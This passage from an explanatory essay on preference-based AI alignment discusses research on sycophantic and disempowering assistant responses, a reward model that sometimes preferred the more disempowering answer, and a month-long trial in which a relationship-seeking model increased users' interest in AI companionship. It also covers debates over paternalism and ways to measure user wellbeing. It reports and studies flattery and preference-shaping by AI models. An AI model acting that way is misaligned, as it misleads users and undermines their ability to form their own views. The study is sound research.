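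The higher approval fits the experiments on sycophancy, but observational data can't show that users approved because of the disempowering behaviour. The conversation's topic could produce the same pattern. Suppose half the rated conversations are about relationships, of which 70% get a thumbs-up, and half are about coding, of which 50% do. The overall rate is 60%. If all the flagged conversations are about relationships and get the usual 70%, their approval rate is 10 points above the overall rate even though the flagged behaviour made no difference. Ratings also come only from users who choose to give them, and users who have just been told they were right may be especially likely to do so.

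A transcript also seldom shows whether someone acted on the advice, let alone what would have happened without it, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a person who still believes a conspiracy theory after a conversation might have kept believing it anyway. The flagged conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model, since the mix of people giving feedback may have changed too.

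In a separate test on prompts written for the purpose, a preference model (another name for a reward model) sometimes preferred the more disempowering response, even though it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This test doesn't depend on which users choose to leave ratings, and it shows that this kind of training signal doesn't reliably discourage disempowering responses.

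### Who gets to say what is good for Maya?

An obvious objection to much of this research is that a psychologist has no right to decide that Maya should apologise. Maya knows her sister and how many times she has apologised before. People's choices are imperfect evidence of what is good for them, but they often base those choices on things that nobody else knows. A developer that overrides them also has its own interests, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity. Researchers collected diverse preference data partly because a few dozen contractors' idea of a good answer had been treated as everyone's. Gathering the views of people in 75 countries and then letting a small team in California decide which of them count would be inconsistent with that aim.

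Critics of preference-based alignment reply that preferences aren't suited to this role. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the view that an AI system is aligned with a person when it satisfies that person's preferences as fully as possible, and with a group when it does the same for their combined preferences. It argues against treating preferences as what human values ultimately consist of, as the foundation of our knowledge about those values, or as the final standard for what a system ought to do. Preferences change, some are antisocial, and behaviour is an unreliable guide to them.

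The paper's alternative is to hold a system to standards that suit its social role, such as assistant, and to have the people affected agree on those standards. We already judge people in many roles this way. A maths tutor who does a pupil's homework may be the pupil's favourite, but he's a bad tutor. Somebody still has to write the standards, though, and if the people affected can't agree on what a good adviser would say to Maya, appealing to the role of adviser won't settle the question.

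Much of the disagreement depends on whether preferences are evidence of welfare or welfare itself. If they are evidence, other evidence can outweigh them, including the person's own regret. Collecting that evidence becomes paternalistic only when someone uses it to take a decision away from the person who should make it. A model that tells Maya her sister might have a point, and then helps her write whatever message she decides on, leaves the choice to her.

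Sharma and colleagues share part of the concern about paternalism. They argue that people have to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs can disempower them even when the aim is to help. They also accept that people sometimes defer willingly and that this isn't harmful in itself. The high approval ratings in their data could reflect a real and lasting wish to let someone else decide.

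A model can influence someone's considered preferences as well as their immediate ones, so following the considered ones may be less fair a compromise than it sounds. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several levels and over several time horizons, and that interaction helps create them. A high score for satisfying preferences therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether a system respected what people wanted or changed it.

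The steering trial shows how this could happen. After a month with a relationship-seeking model, people were more interested in AI companionship than those who had used a relationship-avoiding one. If researchers had then asked them whether such companions should exist, their answers would have been sincere, but the model would have partly shaped them. People's earlier views aren't automatically more authoritative, since people often learn what they like by trying it. Researchers could at least record views before and after, and ask whether people who now want more companionship would have agreed to the change in advance.

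### Measuring service directly

Researchers have several ways to check whether a preferred model also serves people well. Here is how each might apply to Maya's quarrel:

| Measure | What researchers would find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | Whether the sisters are speaking again after a month | People must agree on what counts as success |
| Delayed rating | Which answer Maya thinks was better, a month later | She may judge the advice by luck, or barely remember it |
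| Reflective endorsement | Which kind of answer she wants in future, once she has considered the likely effects | The wording of the question and her use of the model can both sway her |
| Wellbeing follow-up | Whether her loneliness or mood changed, on a validated scale | One conversation is unlikely to make a measurable difference |

Task outcomes are most useful when the user has a clear goal, such as passing an exam or getting a refund. They are less useful for quarrels, because cutting off contact is sometimes the right decision. Delayed ratings let the user judge the result and take little extra work, since researchers only have to send the same person a second question. If the preferred model's lead shrank after a month, as the engagingness gap did in the steering trial, that would suggest the first vote had overstated the model's value.

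PRISM already contains material for a test of reflective endorsement, because every annotator wrote a description of how an AI should behave. Researchers could show each participant some conversations with the winning model and ask how well it had followed their description. Someone who had asked for honest disagreement but voted for flattery could then notice the inconsistency. The test would be hard to call paternalistic, because participants would be judging the model by their own standards.

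Wellbeing is the most expensive to measure, because researchers can't reuse the design of PRISM-X. A person can rate four models in an afternoon, but has only one level of loneliness at the end of the month, and nobody could say which of the four models had caused it. Researchers would need to assign each person to a single model. For two models, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

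$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(1 - r^2)}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 and 0.84 mean the same as in the sample-size formula for win rates. $d$ is the difference to detect, in standard deviations, and $r$ is the correlation between people's scores before and after the study. A high correlation helps because it lets researchers subtract most of the differences between people that existed before the study.

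With $r$ at 0.85, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 870 people, split evenly between two groups. Detecting half that difference takes about 3,500 in total. If researchers split the 530 participants in PRISM-X between plain Llama and the pooled model, they could reliably detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a difference of 0.1 means a random user of the better model does better than a random user of the other only about 53% of the time. But a difference that small could still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

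Such a trial would also have to keep contacting people after they stop using the model. Otherwise, if users who feel worse drop out, the results from those who remain will make the model look better than it was. About 11% of participants in the steering trial's month-long study didn't finish, and many more would leave in ordinary use, where nobody pays people to come back.
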